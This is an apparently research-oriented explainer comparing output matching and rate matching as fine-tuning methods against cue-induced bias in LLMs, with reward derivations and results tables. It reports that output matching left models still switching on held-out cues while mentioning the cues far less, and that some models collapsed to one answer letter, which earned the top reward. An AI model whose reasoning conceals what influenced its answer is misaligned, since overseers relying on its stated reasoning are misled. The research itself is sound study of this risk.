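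Imran and colleagues make the same objection to activation matching, but they tested only output matching, so the objection could be right or wrong. If training removes the cue's trace from the prompt's activations, the model may be less likely to mention the cue. But the activation loss does not cover the response, where the model can still draw on the cue's tokens and discuss them.

### One training bias and five held-out biases

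To test the objection, Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they told to reason step by step, and GPT-OSS-20B, which does so by default. They trained on one of the biases Chua and colleagues had used, Wrong Argument, and held out five others: Suggested Answer, Distractor Fact, Post Hoc, Squares and Wrong Few-Shot. The training questions came from LogiQA and HellaSwag, and the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set written by experts.

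The researchers sampled one response to the clean prompt and one to the wrapped prompt for each test question, and measured two things:

- The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model chose the suggested option only when the cue was present.
- The verbalisation rate is the share of those switched responses containing any text that would make no sense without the cue.

They compared output matching with their own method, rate matching, which trains only how often the model follows the cue. For each method, they also trained a control on two copies of the clean prompt. The table compares each result with the untrained model.

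| Measure | Llama, output matching | Llama, rate matching | GPT-OSS, output matching | GPT-OSS, rate matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, training bias | Fell most | Fell | Fell most | Fell |
| Switch rate, held-out average | Fell | Fell about as much | No significant change | Fell |
| Verbalisation, training bias | Fell substantially | No significant fall | Fell substantially | Fell |
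| Verbalisation, held-out average | Fell substantially | No significant fall | Fell substantially | Rose |

Output matching made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer, even for kinds of cue they had not trained on. The control model for output matching mentioned cues about as often as the untrained model, so fine-tuning on the model's own clean answers does not explain the drop.

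The verbalisation rate could have fallen partly because training changed which responses it counts. Suppose a model sometimes follows a cue openly and sometimes silently, and training stops only the open cases. The verbalisation rate among the remaining switches would fall, even though the model had not learned to hide anything. Switches that happen by chance add to this problem. If a model picks a certain wrong option on 20% of attempts, with or without a cue, it will appear to switch to that option on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions. Models that answer at most about a quarter of the test questions correctly probably make many such switches.

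The held-out results for GPT-OSS-20B are the hardest to explain this way. Output matching did not significantly change the model's average switch rate on those biases, but the model mentioned the cues much less often. On Post Hoc, the only bias that spans two turns of conversation, it switched significantly more often than before training. The Llama results are similar. The two methods reduced switching on the held-out biases about equally, but only output matching significantly reduced mentions of the cues.

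The significance tests understate the uncertainty in these results. Imran and colleagues trained each model at three learning rates and pooled the responses, so the tests account for variation between responses but not between training runs. They also defined a mention leniently, counting oblique references that a reader who didn't know the cue might miss, so the fall in the verbalisation rate could overstate the loss to such a reader.

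### Rewarding the rate

Rate matching uses reinforcement learning. For each question, the current model writes $N$ responses to the clean prompt and $N$ to the wrapped prompt, and a simple classifier checks whether each one chose the suggested option. Let $p_c$ and $p_w$ be the shares that did so on the clean and wrapped prompts, and let $T$ be 1 for a response that chose it and 0 for one that did not. Each wrapped-prompt response then earns the reward

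$$r=-(p_w-p_c)(T-p_w)$$

Suppose the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time on the wrapped prompt and 5% on the clean one. A response that follows the cue earns

$$-(0.40-0.05)(1-0.40)=-0.21$$

and a response that does not follow it earns

$$-(0.40-0.05)(0-0.40)=+0.14$$

The rewards average to zero across the wrapped-prompt responses, so training shifts probability from one kind of response to the other. The rewards shrink as the wrapped-prompt rate approaches the clean rate. If the wrapped-prompt rate fell to 2%, below the clean rate of 5%, following the cue would earn a positive reward, so the method does not train the model to contradict users.

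The formula comes from minimising half the squared gap between the rates. If $p_c$ is held constant, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12(p_w-p_c)^2=(p_w-p_c)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid w)}\big[(T-p_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid w)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning with the reward $r$ moves the weights in the opposite direction and so narrows the gap. Estimating $p_w$ from the same responses that earn the reward introduces a small error, of order $1/N$.

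The reward ignores the reasoning, so a response can discuss the cue at length without following it and still earn +0.14. But training can indirectly reduce mentions of the cue if they usually accompany the behaviour it discourages. In the example above, suppose half the wrapped-prompt responses mention the cue, and 70% of these follow it, compared with 10% of the rest. The responses that mention the cue then earn an average of −0.35 × (0.70 − 0.40) = −0.105, and the others earn an average of +0.105. Training would therefore make the model mention the cue less often.

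This may be what happened to GPT-OSS-20B on the training bias, where rate matching significantly reduced mentions of the cue. When Imran and colleagues added Wrong Few-Shot as a second training bias, rate matching again reduced mentions somewhat, though much less than output matching did. They recommend defining the target behaviour by the final answer and never by the reasoning, but acknowledge that this guarantees nothing. Drori and others showed in 2025 that rewarding outputs alone can still push a model towards reasoning that looks safe. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for mentioning the cue, but did not try it.

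Rate matching could also work without a clean prompt. For Positional Bias, where neither order of the two texts is clean, a developer could use the model's average preference rate across both orders as the target. If the model prefers a text 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, training would pull both rates towards 55%. Imran and colleagues left this bias out of their tests, so nobody has yet shown that this approach works.

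### Fewer questions, more responses

| | Output matching | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a cue | 2,048 | 64 |
| Added instruction examples | 2,048 | 0 |
| Responses generated for training | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Weight updates | 32 | 16 |

Rate matching needed 256 responses per question, 128 to each of the two prompts, and half of them serve only to measure the clean rate. In earlier tuning runs, output matching needed at least 2,000 examples to reduce switching significantly, while rate matching needed only 64. It therefore suits problems where prompt pairs are scarce but responses take little compute to generate. Long reasoning increases the compute required, and Imran and colleagues allowed up to 20,480 tokens per response.

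The large samples reduce noise in the measured rates. With 128 responses, the standard error is about 4 points for a 40% rate and about 2 points for a 5% rate. With only eight responses, the standard error for the 40% rate would be about 17 points, and the model would often receive rewards for a gap that came from chance.

### A target that moves with the model

Rate matching measures the clean rate on the current model at every update, so its target can't go stale the way stored responses can.

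| Method | Responses used in training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Output matching | Stored clean-prompt responses | The original model's responses |
| On-policy training (Han and colleagues) | The current model's wrapped-prompt responses | The original model's probabilities on the clean prompt |
| Output matching as Africa and Mani ran it | None | The current model's token predictions on the clean prompt |
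| Rate matching | The current model's wrapped-prompt responses | The current model's rate on the clean prompt |

The models that Africa and Mani trained with output matching scored near chance on MMLU. A moving target is one possible reason, though their experiment did not isolate its effect.

A moving target can drift in the wrong direction along with the model. Suppose training accidentally raises the rate at which a model picks the suggested wrong option on the clean prompt from 5% to 15%. Once the wrapped-prompt rate is also 15%, every reward is zero, so the reward does not push either rate back to 5%. Rate matching also penalizes moving too far from a fixed reference model, but this only limits the drift.

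Imran and colleagues propose an anchor reward to prevent it. With $p_c^{(0)}$ for the rate before training, each clean-prompt response would earn

$$r_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-(p_c-p_c^{(0)})(T-p_c)$$

In the example, a clean-prompt response that picks the wrong option would earn −0.085, and any other response +0.015, before the developer weights the two rewards. Imran and colleagues did not use the anchor. They picked the suggested wrong option at random, so nothing in a clean prompt points to it, and they argue that the rate at which the model chooses it there could drift only if the model's clean answers changed overall, for instance in accuracy. After rate matching, clean accuracy rose from 13% to 18% for Llama and went from 11% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. Both changes were within the margins of error.

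### When the target drifted

Gupta and colleagues later ran the same training code on two models and found the kind of overall change that the argument allows. At five of the seven learning rates they tried, Gemma-2-2B-it collapsed and gave the same answer to nearly every question. A model that always answers D chooses the suggested option equally often with and without the cue. It therefore gets zero, the highest possible reward, on every question, and the reward does not push it away from that answer.

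Even in the run selected for Gemma, the model answered D on 54% of clean questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 45.8%, compared with 45.4% before training, so stable accuracy is poor evidence that the target has not drifted.

The researchers then tried the anchor on Gemma. The table shows, as percentages, how often a wrong cue changed an answer the model got right on the clean prompt, and how often the trained model gave its most common answer letter on clean prompts.

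| Model and training | Trained cue | Held-out cues | Favourite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 49.0 | 54.6 | – |
| Gemma, output matching | 11.6 | 42.1 | 31 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 54 |
| Gemma, rate matching with anchor | 14.3 | 35.1 | 30 |
| Llama, none | 55.5 | 42.1 | – |
| Llama, output matching | 35.0 | 42.1 | 30 |
| Llama, rate matching | 4.2 | 18.8 | 35 |

The anchor removed Gemma's preference for D and some of its apparent resistance to cues. Much of that resistance came from the preference, because a model that leans towards D will often ignore cues for other letters. After a correction for letter preferences, the reduction on held-out cues was 18.9 points with rate matching, 20.0 with the anchor and 16.4 with output matching. On Llama, rate matching was still far ahead after the same correction, at 19.4 points against 0.3.

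The anchor did not prevent every collapse. At the two highest of four learning rates, the anchored models' combined score for accuracy and resistance fell almost to zero. A model that always gave one letter would still get some questions right, so these models had probably stopped giving valid answers. The code leaves invalid answers out of the rates, the gradient and the penalty, so nothing would have pushed the models back towards valid answers.

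Imran and colleagues may have avoided such collapses because they trained for only 16 updates, compared with about 300 in the later experiment. The code also rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard size. As the real gaps close, this could magnify chance differences between the two rates, which would make long runs riskier. The method was not designed for the answer format in the later experiment, where the models gave a single letter and no reasoning. Those runs therefore provide no evidence about mentions of the cue.

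An anchor reintroduces a stored target, but only as one number per question, with no wording or reasoning that could become outdated. The number itself can still become outdated. After a change in refusal policy, the old refusal rates would pull the model back toward the abandoned policy until the developer measured them again on the updated model. The classifier may also need replacing, as the jailbreak filter would, because a model could match a refusal rate perfectly and still give dangerous details whenever it answers.
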